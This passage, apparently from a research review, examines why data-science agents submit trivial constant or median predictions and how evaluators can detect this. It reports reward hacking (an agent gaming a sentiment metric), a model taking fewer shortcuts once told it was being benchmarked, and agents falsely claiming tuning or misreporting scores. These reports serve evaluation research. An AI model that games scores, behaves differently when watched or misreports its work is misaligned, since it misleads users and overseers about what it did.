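Broken tools are at most part of the explanation for trivial fallbacks. In the fault experiments, agents usually found a workaround after the errors that most resembled a missing library. DeepSeek-R1 submitted a median in IDA-Bench, the benchmark built from Kaggle notebooks, but the IDA-Bench paper describes no tool failure in that run. Other possible explanations are a preference for short runs, the rewards used in training, a belief that the task is infeasible, early commitment to a first attempt, lack of skill, and the instructions.

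A simple inequality shows how they relate. Suppose an agent has written a valid constant file and can either submit it or keep working. It should keep working if

*p* × *G* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that more work leads to a better submission, *G* is how much more that submission is worth to the agent than the constant, and *c* is the cost of the extra work. Language models may not calculate anything like this, but each explanation affects a different part of it. An agent that prefers short runs acts as if *c* were high. Training or instructions that reward any valid file make *G* small. For an agent without the necessary skill, *p* really is low, while an agent that wrongly considers the task infeasible only acts as if it were. An agent that commits early never makes the comparison.

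### A preference for short runs

Nie and colleagues favour this explanation, writing that a "preference for minimizing trajectory length" leads agents to abandon complex strategies when they run into technical problems. They infer this from individual runs and from the gap between the valid-submission and above-median rates. They did not check whether runs that ended in fallbacks were shorter than others, or vary the agents' incentive to keep runs short. The gap would be the same if the agents had worked for hours and failed.

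Agents often don't take the quickest route on other tasks, as they would if they generally preferred short runs. On DSGym's biology questions, Nie and colleagues saw agents write sophisticated algorithms from scratch when the environment already had library functions for them. In IDA-Bench, Li and colleagues gave every model the same system prompt, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 18.2 exchanges with the simulated user per task and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 5.3. Gemini asked for approval so often that it sometimes ran out of exchanges. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12 pieces of code per task, as many as DeepSeek-V3, so a general habit of writing less code doesn't explain its median submission.

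Agents can also keep revising their work for hours. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the development histories of people and agents on seven Kaggle competitions. The agents ran OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini for up to 12 hours in one of two scaffolds. Codex, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, edits a single set of files, while MLEvolve develops several branches of a tree of candidate programs. The 18 Codex runs averaged 32 versions of the code, about as many as the human histories in the full dataset. The agents worked in a loop that kept returning scores to them, so this doesn't show when they would have stopped on their own.

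Training can change how long an agent works. Nie and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 example solutions to data-analysis questions. Another model had screened the examples, partly for whether the agent recovered from its errors. After training, the model took more turns per task, and its accuracy on a set of hard financial questions rose from 2.9% to 33.1%. Short runs may therefore be partly a habit learned from examples. But the examples also taught methods, so the longer runs may not have caused the improvement.

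### Rewards for validity

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat behavior that earned a high reward. If most of the reward comes from producing a valid file, training does little to encourage ambitious programs that might fail to produce one.

The reward in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025) is a useful example. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on 12 MLE-bench contests and had it write one complete program at a time. A program that failed completely earned −10, and one that got partway earned 0.1 more for each of five steps it completed: importing libraries, loading data, building a model, training it, and running it on the test data. A program that produced a valid file earned its contest score, generally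 between −1 and 1.

A program that completes all five steps but fails to save its file therefore scores about −9.5. In a contest scored by AUC, producing any valid file adds about ten points, while replacing constant predictions with an excellent model adds less than half a point.

Suppose a constant always works and has an AUC of 0.5. An ambitious program reaches 0.9 but works only with probability *q*. Its expected reward is

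0.9*q* − 9.5(1 − *q*) = 10.4*q* − 9.5,

which exceeds 0.5 only if *q* is above 96%. Other rewards give very different thresholds:

| Reward | Failed program | Constant | Working model | How often the model must work to be the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity only | 0 | 1 | 1 | It is never better |
| Yang and colleagues' reward | −9.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | More than 96% of the time |
| Raw score, with failures at zero | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | More than 56% of the time |
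| Normalised score, with gold at an AUC of 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | Any chance is enough |

The penalty for failure matters most when the agent has only one attempt. A DSGym agent can save a constant prediction as its submission before it tries to build a model, so if the modeling code crashes, the agent loses only time. It might still be too cautious if its developers had trained it under a rule that penalized failure more harshly.

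In practice, Yang and colleagues' reward did not generally teach the model to submit constants. After training, the small model had the best score on 8 of the 12 contests, ahead of much larger models that used prompting alone. Its best error on a leaf-classification contest fell from 0.884 to 0.124. Yang and colleagues also report that partial credit gradually steered the model away from import errors and towards better features and settings.

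The agent did less well in a contest to find the words that carry a tweet's sentiment. When only the final score counted, it stopped using the training data. It copied the contest's overlap formula into its program and searched each test tweet for the best phrase, without any machine learning. The program had no access to the correct phrases, so it may have compared each candidate with the tweet itself, in which case the best match would be the whole tweet.

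The final version of the training, which included partial credit, raised the score on this contest from 0.027 to 0.596. Tam and colleagues' do-nothing submission, which returns every tweet unchanged, scores 0.593. On their normalised scale, where gold is 100, the trained agent would score about 2. It could have made nearly all of its progress by learning to return the whole tweet.

### Rewards for speed

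Yang and colleagues also found a bias towards quick programs. To save time, they had many programs running in parallel and updated the model as results arrived, without waiting for the slow ones. They estimate that in a period *T*, the number of results from one type of program is about

*n* = *πT*/Δ*t*,

where *π* is the probability that the model chooses that type and Δ*t* is its running time. Each result changes the model in proportion to the program's advantage, which is roughly how far its reward exceeds the average.

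For example, suppose the agent is equally likely to write a program that predicts the median and one that trains a real model. Both have a positive advantage because many other programs crash and lower the average reward.

| | Median | Real model |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 1 minute | 60 minutes |
| Advantage | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Results in 10 hours | 300 | 5 |
| Total effect on training | 60 | 3 |
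| Total effect if each result is multiplied by its running time | 60 | 180 |

The real model has three times the advantage, but the median has 20 times the effect on training. Yang and colleagues correct this by multiplying each update by the program's running time, which cancels Δ*t* and gives the real model the larger effect.

Their formula probably overstates the problem. It is correct if the computers divide their *time* between the two types of program according to *π*. But if each computer picks a new program whenever it finishes the last one, the two types finish equally often in the long run, although the slow ones take up most of the time. Multiplying by running time would then favour slow programs too much.

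Speed can still matter because quick results arrive first, so the agent may already have shifted towards submitting medians by the time the first real model finishes. Slow programs are also more likely to hit a time limit and get no reward. If the median has a negative advantage, though, frequent results make the agent abandon it sooner.

Yang and colleagues observed a shift towards faster solutions. In a contest about requests for free pizza, the average running time fell sharply during training, and the agent settled on a logistic regression that ran in under a second and scored 0.64. This was neither a trivial fallback nor a poor result, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored 0.627 and 0.638 with a scaffold and far more time. The small model reached 0.663 after the corrected training.

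Developers may also reward speed on purpose. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) describes a method for training agents to maximise reward per unit of time. The method estimates the agent's long-run reward rate, multiplies it by the time each action takes, and subtracts the result from that action's reward. This makes sense when long waits are a problem, but its effect on fallbacks depends on how much reward a constant prediction receives. If a constant receives 0.5 after one minute and a real model receives 0.9 after an hour, the constant's reward per minute is over 30 times higher. If the reward is the normalised score, the constant receives nothing and the real model does better.

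Short training tasks reduce the difference in running time between simple and complex models. Zhou and colleagues trained agents on synthetic contests with at most 200 examples, where most models run in seconds. An agent trained under their limit of 90 seconds per execution might still learn to avoid long computations and keep avoiding them on tasks that allow hours.

These results show that training rewards can produce shortcuts, but Yang and colleagues studied a small model that wrote single programs. The results are not evidence about how OpenAI trained GPT-5.1, so we can only guess at the role of rewards in the car-pose run.

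### A belief that the task is infeasible

The car-pose agent may have taken two near-zero correlations as a sign that the images were useless. The "strategic defeatism" in ComplexMCP, where agents treated temporary glitches as permanent, would be a similar mistake. If such false beliefs cause fallbacks, truthfully telling the agent that a good solution is feasible should make fallbacks less common.

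*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that a single sentence about a task can change whether an agent takes a shortcut. The author, a member of the research group Goodhart Labs, ran Claude Fable 5.2 on a test task with a deliberately tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

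The effect comes from one task and one added line, which the author chose as the most telling of the changes tried in earlier tests. The post describes the work as very tentative. Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in close to 0% of runs on almost all the other tasks in Goodhart Labs' benchmark even without the line, so the line had little room to reduce them there. Two tasks accounted for most of the model's average shortcut rate of about 10%.

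The added line was also about being tested, not about whether the task was feasible. It shows that information about a task can change a model's behaviour, but doesn't test whether pessimism causes fallbacks. If a model avoids shortcuts when it recognises a benchmark, evaluators may also underestimate how often it uses fallbacks in ordinary use.

### Early commitment

An agent may also fall back on a simple method because it submits too early and then builds on that first attempt. In IDA-Bench, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 tended to explore the data and write submission files before the simulated user had given the relevant instructions. They sometimes kept their first, oversimplified method until the end, as DeepSeek-R1 did with its medians.

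The system prompt may have contributed, because it told agents to follow the user's requests strictly and avoid unnecessary steps. An agent might read that as a reason not to build a more complex model. But the prompt doesn't explain why DeepSeek-R1 submitted a median before the user had finished giving instructions. The simulated user had an average of eight pieces of advice from the original notebook to pass on, so following the requests would normally have led the agent to do more than submit a median.

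TraceML offers broader evidence that agents rarely reconsider an approach, though it concerns agents already building real models. Yan and colleagues count an edit as a pivot if it changes the model type, data representation, training objective or validation method. People pivoted on 25% of edits, Codex on 9% and MLEvolve on 58%.

More pivots did not mean better progress. Yan and colleagues scored each of the three edits after a pivot as +1 if it improved the result and −1 if it made it worse. The average was +0.089 for people and −0.008 for MLEvolve, whose edits made the result worse about as often as they improved it.

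The agents also rarely went back to an approach they had abandoned. The strongest human competitors did so on 9% of the versions where it was possible, and 78% of those returns ended with a better score than the version they went back to. Codex returned once across all its runs, and MLEvolve never did. Codex still recovered from drops in score at a higher rate than the top human group, by continuing to adjust its current solution.

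Codex often combined several models, but 78% of its edits to these combinations changed only the weights of the existing models. Adding or replacing a model made people's next version 6.4 percentage points more likely to improve, while changing only the weights made it 5.8 points less likely to improve.

MLEvolve may show zero returns partly because Yan and colleagues treated each path from the root of the search tree to its tip as a separate history. If the search goes back to an old program and develops it in a new direction, it starts a new path, and neither path contains a return. The comparison with people is also loose, because people worked over weeks and the records include only the versions they saved publicly. Yan and colleagues found that their main results held when they applied similar filters to both groups.

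Both scaffolds ran the same language model, but one pivoted over six times as often as the other, so the scaffold strongly affects how readily an agent changes direction. Codex worked in a single directory without a history of branches, so it would have had to rebuild an old approach to return to it.

### Missing skill

Some agents may stop because they lack the knowledge to build anything better. Nie and colleagues found that 85–96% of the failures they sampled on the biology questions came from misunderstanding the field or its tools. In prediction tasks, they also found that agents passed outdated arguments such as `early_stopping_rounds` to LightGBM, a common library for tree-based models.

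A constant prediction can be the better submission for an agent with limited skill. In a contest to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, scored by log loss (lower is better), Tam and colleagues report 1.096 for a do-nothing submission. Yang and colleagues compiled earlier results for the same contest, in which Llama 3.1 405B averaged 1.269, GPT-4o 1.451 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.211. All three would have done better by predicting the class frequencies for every row. These are old models, but an agent that knew it was likely to produce such results would have had good reason to submit a constant.

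Lack of skill doesn't fully explain the car-pose run. GPT-5.1 may not have been able to train a good pose detector within the time limit, but it knew how to test predictions on held-out data, since it did so in the web-traffic contest.

A lack of skill also doesn't explain the IDA-Bench case well, because the simulated user could supply the notebook author's methods. But DeepSeek-R1 may have been unable to carry them out, since it matched the human baseline on only three of 25 tasks.

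### The instructions and the interface

DSGym's prediction tasks give credit for a file of constant predictions but none for an honest report of failure. This can explain why an agent that has given up submits a constant instead of reporting failure, but not why it gave up. Both GPT-5.1 runs had the same scoring rules, yet only the web-traffic agent tested its method, so the difference must come from something about the task or from chance.

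Yan and colleagues' results also suggest that instructions have a limited effect. They gave Codex a short planning prompt based on human practice and tracked six of its habits. Three moved closer to the level of the top human competitors, and three moved further away.

### How to separate the explanations

Several of these explanations can be true at once. An agent may prefer short runs because of its training rewards, and may also correctly believe that it will fail because it lacks skill. Scoring rules that give no credit for honest reports could then determine what it submits. A lack of skill is harder to combine with a mistaken belief that the task is infeasible, because the belief is only mistaken if the agent could have succeeded.

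An evaluator could separate these two explanations by pausing runs just before the agent submits a constant prediction. The evaluator would ask the agent, in a copy of the conversation, how likely another hour of work is to produce a better file, then make the original run continue for an hour. Zhang and colleagues used copies of conversations to ask whether search results were useful.

If agents estimate a 10% chance of success but succeed in 60% of the continued runs, they are too pessimistic. If they estimate 10% and succeed in 10%, they lack the skill and their estimate is accurate. If they estimate 60% and succeed in 60%, they stopped for another reason, such as a preference for short runs or a reward that makes improvement seem worthless. The estimates need checking against behaviour, because agents do not always describe their own work accurately. In the Goodhart Labs tests, Fable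 5.2 sometimes reported different numbers from those in its code.

Evaluators could test the other explanations by changing one part of the run at a time, on tasks where they already know that a good solution is feasible:

| Change | Fallbacks should become rarer if the cause is |
|---|---|
| Every run lasts the same number of turns, so stopping early saves nothing | A preference for short runs |
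| The prompt says truthfully that a solution within the limits has beaten the median | A belief that the task is infeasible |
| A fresh copy of the agent takes over, with the data and error messages but without the first submission | Early commitment |
| The agent receives an outline of a method that works | Missing skill |
| A documented report of failure earns some credit | The instructions and scoring |
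| Developers train the same model again with a reward that gives a constant nothing | Training rewards |

Some of these changes alter more than one factor at once. An outline of a working method also shows the agent that the task is feasible, so the comparison group should receive that information without the outline. A fresh copy of the agent makes a new attempt and also hasn't seen the first submission, so evaluators should compare it with a fresh copy that has.

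The training experiment would take the most compute, but it is practical with a small model. Yang and colleagues needed one to three days per contest on eight GPUs.

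## How can evaluators find trivial fallbacks in the record of a run?

All of these experiments depend on counting trivial fallbacks correctly. A long run can take hundreds of turns, so it is less work for evaluators to test the submission file first, then the code, and to read the full trajectory only for runs that still look suspicious and a random sample of the others.

The table gives the results of nine tests on the two GPT-5.1 runs described earlier. Tests marked "Proposal" follow from the definition of a trivial fallback but have no measured error rates.

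| Test | Car-pose run | Web-traffic run | Published use |
|---|---|---|---|
| File: how many distinct predictions? | One for all 2,021 photographs | One per article, repeated for 62 days | Naik and colleagues |
| File: does it match the sample file? | Unlikely, since the values are training medians | Only where the median is zero | Proposal |
| File: is the score close to the do-nothing score? | Probably, at percentile 4.57 | No, the held-out error was 13% below the last-value forecast's | Tam and colleagues' normalised score |
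| Code: did the agent fit a model? | No | No | Naik and colleagues |
| Code: do the predictions follow shuffled inputs? | No | Yes, if articles swap histories | Proposal |
| Trajectory: what followed each error? | Two crude ways of counting cars, then medians | No error in the printed record | Partly in Naik and colleagues |
| Trajectory: which alternatives did the agent try? | None for the pose | Three other forecasts | Naik and colleagues |
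| Trajectory: did it validate its final choice? | No | Yes, on 62 held-out days | Naik and colleagues |
| Summary: does it disclose the fallback? | Unknown | Unknown | Partly in Kaynar and colleagues |

### Tests on the submission file

Evaluators can count distinct predictions in seconds, but they have to choose the right unit. The count over the whole web-traffic file is large because articles have different medians. Each article has only one distinct prediction, so an evaluator who counted by article would see a constant.

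An agent could also defeat the count by adding a tiny random number to each prediction. For numerical targets, a better measure is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the training target. This ratio is 0 for a constant prediction, and tiny random additions barely change it.

The right threshold depends on how predictable the target is. Suppose the predictions are calibrated, so that cases with a prediction of 30 have an average true value of 30. The variance of the target is then the variance of the predictions plus the mean squared error, which gives

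spread = √(1 − RMSE²/*σ*²),

where RMSE is the root mean squared error and *σ* the standard deviation of the target.

Naik and colleagues describe a reviewer that ignored this. In a contest on predicting concrete strength, their reviewing agent added a rule that the spread must be at least 0.80. The RMSE was about 12.1 and *σ* was 16.4, so a calibrated model would have a spread of about 0.68. Reaching 0.80 would have required an RMSE near 9.8. Over the first two attempts, the predictions failed the rule at every review after the reviewer added it, even though the second attempt reached the 90.6th percentile.

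Comparing the score with the do-nothing score can also flag real models as fallbacks. In a contest on used-car prices, *σ* was $78,820, roughly the error from predicting the mean price for every car. One agent's first gradient-boosted model had a cross-validated error of $77,243, only 2% lower, and reached the 9.7th percentile. A later combination of models had an error of $72,590, only 8% below *σ*, but reached the 80.5th percentile. An evaluator who flagged every file within 10% of the do-nothing error would flag both. Tam and colleagues' normalised score largely avoids this problem because it measures the gain against the distance to a gold medal.

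A constant file can also come from a bug, as it did in the speech contest where an agent labelled every clip "unknown". File tests can miss trivial fallbacks such as DeepSeek-R1's group medians from IDA-Bench, because the values vary from row to row. They can also miss a renamed sample file containing random numbers, unless the evaluator compares it with the original.

### Tests on the code

An evaluator can check that the code contains a training step, that the step ran without an error, and that its predictions reached the submission file. Neither GPT-5.1 run fitted a model, so this test flags the sensible web-traffic baseline along with the car-pose fallback.

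The last of these checks is easy to forget. An agent may train a model, find that it performs badly, and submit medians instead. A search for training code would miss this fallback because the code is there. Naik and colleagues describe a milder mix-up in a contest on recognising handwritten digits, where the agent's best model was a neural network but its submission matched the predictions of an earlier tree-based model row for row. Their reviewer found this by comparing the submitted file with the predictions the agent had saved for each model.

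Shuffling the test inputs shows whether the predictions depend on them. The evaluator leaves the row identifiers in place, gives each row the inputs of another row, and runs the prediction code again. If row *i* receives the inputs of row *π*(*i*), a model that treats each row separately should give

new prediction for row *i* = old prediction for row *π*(*i*).

The car-pose predictions would stay the same if evaluators shuffled the photographs, because the code never used them. In the web-traffic run, swapping two articles' histories would swap their forecasts, but shuffling the dates within the forecasting period would change nothing. The test is quick if the agent saved its trained model, but may take hours if the code has to train it again.

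The evaluator can also shuffle the training labels, as in a standard permutation test. A real model's predictions should change a great deal, since the labels no longer match the inputs. The car-pose file would be identical, because the median pose and the median number of cars do not depend on which photograph each label belongs to.

A version that takes more compute reruns the whole agent on the shuffled labels. The inputs are then useless for predicting the labels, so a constant prediction is the correct choice. An agent that reports an excellent validation score on this data has let answers leak into its validation or made up the score. An agent that submits the same constant on the real data may never have checked whether the inputs were useful.

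These tests also flag the speech-recognition bug, because every clip loaded as silence and the predictions could not depend on the inputs. Naik and colleagues' reviewer found the cause by checking that the predicted probabilities were identical for every clip, then tracing the code to file paths that did not exist. Simple fallbacks that use a few of the inputs can still pass. For example, if a fallback predicts the median price for each car's brand, its predictions change when cars swap brands, though they may be far less accurate than a trained model's.

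### Tests on the trajectory

Once evaluators know what the agent submitted, they can look for the reason by listing every error and timeout, along with what the agent did after each one. In the car-pose run, the main entry is the failed cv2 import.

A similar case in Naik and colleagues' runs shows that the list is useful even when the submission contains a real model. In a contest on telling icebergs from ships in radar images, an agent wrote a neural network to learn from the images directly. It then found that the TensorFlow library was missing and went back to tree-based models trained on hand-made image statistics. PyTorch, which could also train the network, was installed, but the agent discovered this only after the reviewer pointed out that no attempt had used the images themselves. The agent had retreated after a technical error, though not to a trivial fallback, and the submission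 file would not have shown this.

The evaluator should also check how the agent validated its choice. In a contest with data on heat flux, an agent adjusted its model's predictions with a correction curve, and the error fell from 0.073994 to 0.073592. However, the agent measured this error on the same rows it had used to fit the curve. When the reviewer fitted the curve on four-fifths of the data and scored it on the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth, the error was 0.074386, worse than without the correction.

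A reviewer who reads only one attempt can raise a false alarm. An agent that keeps its files between attempts might submit a median on its fifth attempt because a trained model did no better on its second. Naik and colleagues therefore direct the reviewer to earlier transcripts in six of their criteria. Reviewers who start by looking for errors can also miss fallbacks that followed no visible error, such as DeepSeek-R1's first median submission.

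### Checking the final summary

Evaluators check the summary last because they can't judge its accuracy until they know what the agent did. The agent may have disclosed the fallback, left it out, or made a false claim about it. A disclosed fallback is still a trivial fallback, but it does not mislead the user.

Agents sometimes claim to have done work that they never did. In IDA-Bench, Li and colleagues give examples of agents that said they had tuned a model when they had not. An evaluator can check such a claim by looking for code that tried several settings and for output comparing them.

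Claims about numbers are easier to check automatically. Kaynar and colleagues first had a language model judge whether an agent's answer was fabricated. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. They then switched to code that searches the tools' outputs for the answer's main values and recalculates sums, averages and counts from the data the agent had retrieved.

An agent's description of its work can be false even when the numbers in it match the run's output. If the car-pose agent had written that its "pose-estimation model" placed cars at a typical distance of 44.89 metres, the number would have matched its output, but the description would have been false because there was no model.

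An agent can report a wrong score without having submitted a fallback. In the digit contest, an agent reported an accuracy of 0.9922, but its saved predictions gave 0.9899. It had recorded each network's best score during training, then made its predictions with the networks from the end of training. The submission still came from a real model that had taken considerable work.

Kaynar and colleagues' grading scheme needs a change before evaluators can use it on prediction contests. It counts an answer as an honest failure when the agent says only that the results are in a file, and many data-science summaries could fit that description. A car-pose agent that wrote "predictions saved to submission.csv" would be graded as honest without having admitted any failure.

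### Agreement between labellers

Different labellers, human or automated, may reach different conclusions when they apply these tests. Nie and colleagues labelled their 400 sampled failures on DSGym's data-analysis questions by hand. In describing their method, they do not report how many people labelled each run, whether the labellers worked independently, or how often they agreed.

Sampling error is a minor concern for the biology questions. The larger models each failed between 51 and 67 of the 90, so the 50 runs sampled per model cover at least 74% of its failures. Labelling error could be much larger, but estimating it would require a second set of labels. The lowest published share of failures due to misunderstanding the field is 85%, which would be 42.5 of 50 runs, so the denominators may have varied or some runs may have had more than one label.

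Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

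For example, suppose 5% of runs contain a fallback and two labellers each mark 5% of runs as fallbacks at random. They agree on about 90% of runs (0.95² + 0.05²), but their kappa is about 0. Simple agreement would therefore be a poor measure on a benchmark where fallbacks are rare.

Kaynar and colleagues had two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, label the same 216 runs in two ways.

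| What the judges labelled | Agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement | Runs on which they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of behaviour, such as a retry loop, drift or fabrication | 67% | 0.58 | about 21% | about 71 |
| Final answer checked against the truth | 94% | 0.91 | about 33% | about 13 |

The last two columns are calculated from the others. The rough 95% intervals are 0.50 to 0.66 for the first kappa and 0.86 to 0.96 for the second, so chance does not explain the difference. The judges agreed much more often when they had a correct answer to compare with than when they had to interpret the agent's behaviour.

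The labels may be wrong even when agreement is high, because both judges come from the same company and may make the same mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also one of the four agents in the experiment, so it judged some of its own runs if the sample covered all four.

Labelling a submission as a trivial fallback requires a judgement about what the agent could have done. Evaluators can make the label more objective by asking labellers narrower questions, such as whether the agent fitted a model after the last error or scored its final method on held-out data, and combining the answers with a fixed rule. Labellers would still have to judge whether something better was feasible, but as a separate question, and only for runs that had failed the other tests.

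### Rules as labellers

A program that applies fixed rules will label the same run the same way every time, but the label can still be wrong. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, tested how agents cope when the same tools have different but equivalent definitions. They sorted failed runs into seven types by checking a list of rules in order and assigning the type of the first rule that matched. For example, a run that reached the turn limit was labeled as a turn-limit failure, whatever else had gone wrong.

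To audit the rules, Liu and colleagues took 150 failed runs, removed the automatic labels and some technical flags, and had three language models label the runs again. At least two of the three agreed on 88% of the runs. The majority label matched the automatic one in 77% of the cases where the two could be compared.

The comparison left out two types of failure, which covered 45 of the 150 runs. The rules for both rely on flags that the auditors had removed, and no labeller chose either type. If these runs are counted as mismatches, the majority label matched the automatic one in only about 45–54% of all 150 runs. Most of the difference comes from the missing evidence, so this figure does not mean the rules were wrong half the time. The audit also had no human labels, and Liu and colleagues use the types only to compare groups of runs, not to explain individual ones.

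The same problem would affect an audit of trivial fallbacks. DSGym's condensed records omit the agents' closing summaries, so no labeller could tell from them whether an agent had disclosed its fallback. Evaluators who publish labels should also publish the evidence each label depends on.

### Scoring criteria learned from trajectories

Instead of writing rules by hand, Naik and colleagues derived them from 187 attempts at DSGym's easy competitions. Their system, AdaPRA, uses rubrics, which are written criteria with conditions for passing and failing. They built the rubrics in four steps:

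1. They ranked the attempts at each competition by leaderboard percentile and marked roughly the top and bottom quarters. Comparing attempts at the same competition keeps the difficulty of the task constant.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each attempt's transcript, files and summary, knowing how well the attempt had done. It listed two to six behaviours that might explain the result, with quoted evidence, for a total of 906.
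3. They kept the good behaviours from top attempts and the problems from bottom attempts, which left 519.
4. The same model grouped these into 17 rubrics. The researchers added two by hand to catch attempts that merely repeat earlier ones.

The first list of behaviours gives evaluators a reason to read trajectories as well as files. The model could find evidence for 235 of the 342 good behaviours in the files alone, but 344 of the 564 problems were visible only in the trajectory. An agent that abandons a better approach may leave no trace of it in its files.

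Showing the model a run's result can bias its explanation. If an untested median prediction happened to beat the other attempts at a competition, the model would look for good behaviour in that run and might count its simplicity as a strength. The researchers report that 378 of the 387 discarded behaviours fitted an existing rubric, but the model that wrote the rubrics also made this check. They judge the system mainly by whether it raises the agents' scores, and do not report how often people agree with its verdicts.

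The rubrics are also not designed to catch trivial fallbacks. Only one mentions constant predictions. To pass it, a submission must be complete and contain "non-trivial (non-constant, non-NaN) predictions" (NaN marks a missing number). But its conditions for failing cover only missing, empty, corrupted or mismatched files, so a complete file of medians meets neither the conditions for passing nor those for failing. The reviewer gives a probability of passing instead of a yes or no, and that probability would presumably be low for such a file. This rubric is one of five with no counterpart in a set that experts wrote by hand.

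Other rubrics would not fully penalise the car-pose run. The cross-validation rubric does not apply if the agent trained no model. The crash rubric penalises an agent for hitting the same error three or more times, so an agent that gives up after one failed import passes. A rubric for trivial fallbacks would need to penalise an agent that drops its approach after an error without trying a reasonable substitute or testing what it submits.

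AdaPRA's reviewer can also write new rubrics for a particular competition. When the reviewer could run code, 23 of the 94 rubrics it added checked whether the predictions themselves looked sensible, compared with 5 of 83 when it could only read. Evaluators who use a language model to look for fallbacks should therefore let it run calculations on the submission file.

On the hard competitions, this kind of review cost about $6 per attempt, three times as much as running the agent. The reviewer checked each attempt repeatedly while the agent was working, so a single review at the end would cost less.

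### From flagged runs to a rate

Suppose the file and code tests flag 150 of an evaluator's 1,000 runs. The evaluator reads those 150 trajectories and finds 90 trivial fallbacks, 40 sensible baselines and 20 bugs. A fallback rate of 9% is correct only if the tests missed no fallbacks in the other 850 runs.

The evaluator therefore also reads a random 85 of the 850 unflagged runs and finds two more fallbacks. Scaling up by ten gives an estimated 20 fallbacks among the unflagged runs and 110 in total, or 11% of all runs. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on only two cases in the sample. The 95% interval for the unflagged runs is about 2 to 70 fallbacks, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 9% to 16%. Reading more unflagged runs would narrow this range, while rereading the flagged runs would only help correct labelling mistakes.

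## What makes agents do the real work more often?

Researchers have tried to make agents more persistent or more careful through longer reasoning, repeated attempts, monitoring, planning steps and training. The studies below measured valid files, accuracy or fabrication. None counted trivial fallbacks before and after the change, so readers have to infer the effect on fallbacks.

Instructions alone don't seem to be enough. DSGym's prompt for prediction tasks already includes instructions to build a model, validate it, try other approaches when results are poor, and submit only when there is enough evidence. GPT-5.1 had these instructions and still predicted eleven identical cars for every photograph.

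### More reasoning

Developers can set how much a reasoning model writes out before it acts. Extra reasoning might help an agent think of a substitute for a missing library or notice that a constant is a poor answer. When Nie and colleagues raised GPT-5.1's reasoning effort on the hard competitions, its valid-submission rate rose at each step, but its above-median rate dipped at medium effort and then rose at high effort.

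The dip at medium effort is probably an artefact, because the rate without reasoning seems to leave out competitions where the agent produced no valid file. Across all 42 competitions, medium effort produced five more valid files than no reasoning but no more good ones, and some of those five may have been fallbacks.

The easier competitions show a steadier gain. These counts are calculated from the published rates:

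| Competitions | No reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above median, easy split (36) | 15 | 23 | 27 |
| Above median, MLE-bench Lite (22) | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Above median, hard split (42) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Above median, all (100) | 23 | 33 | 43 |
| Valid files, all (100) | 80 | 87 | 92 |

Across all 100 competitions, high effort added 12 valid files and 20 above-median results, so it raised the quality of the submissions as well as their number. The evidence on the hard split is much weaker. If medium and high effort differed on only three competitions there, all three would favor the same effort level by chance a quarter of the time.

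### Repeated attempts with a score

A DSGym agent submits one file and never sees its score. MLEvolver, the agent system that Tam and colleagues built in November 2026, makes 100 attempts at each competition and sees a score after every valid one. Each attempt has five steps:

1. The language model reads the history and decides whether to propose a new approach, refine the current solution or debug a failure.
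2. It picks relevant lessons from a library of notes on earlier attempts.
3. It writes a program that trains a model and saves a submission.
4. MLE-bench's grader scores the file, and the model receives the score and any error messages.
5. The model records new lessons if it has learned any.

A hundred attempts don't fit into the 32,000 tokens the model can read at once. MLEvolver therefore condenses each attempt to a few sentences and lets the model reopen the full record of any attempt it needs. In tests on ten competitions, this gave the model access to 42 past attempts on average, compared with 6 when the scaffold kept only the latest attempts in full. MLEvolver also deletes any lesson the model has not picked for five attempts in a row.

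With OpenAI's gpt-6-sol and the same number of attempts, MLEvolver won medals in 16 of the 22 MLE-bench Lite competitions, OpenEvolve in 14 and AIDE in 13. The choice of language model mattered more than the memory design. In the ten-competition tests, switching from gpt-oss-120b to gpt-6-sol raised the basic scaffold's normalised score from 70.5 to 93.2. Condensing the history added 5.6 points with gpt-oss-120b and 1.5 with gpt-6-sol.

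This loop gives the agent little reason to settle for a constant prediction. The agent sees at once that the file scores no better than chance, and it can't end the run early by submitting it. Tam and colleagues did not count constant submissions among the 100 attempts, but the final scores are so high that very few of the final submissions could have been constant.

The medal rate can't be compared with a single run's, because MLEvolver could check its test score 100 times and keep the best attempt. Some of that score may be luck. If 100 equally good submissions had independent random errors in their scores, the best would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The real inflation is smaller because the grader uses the same test rows each time, but it could still be substantial in one competition that has only 64 test recordings.

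Outside a benchmark, nobody has the hidden answers, so the agent would need a score on held-out training data instead. A scaffold could calculate that score after every attempt and show it next to the score of the best constant prediction.

More attempts have diminishing returns. In Tam and colleagues' tests, the normalised score rose by an average of 41.6 points in the first 50 attempts and 2.9 in the next 50. *Termination Lag* (2026) also found excess work in software repair, where a median of 35–60% of the steps in successful runs came after the agent's first correct patch. An agent can overwrite a correct patch during those extra steps, so a scaffold that makes agents work longer should keep the best earlier version, as MLEvolver does.

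### Varied plans

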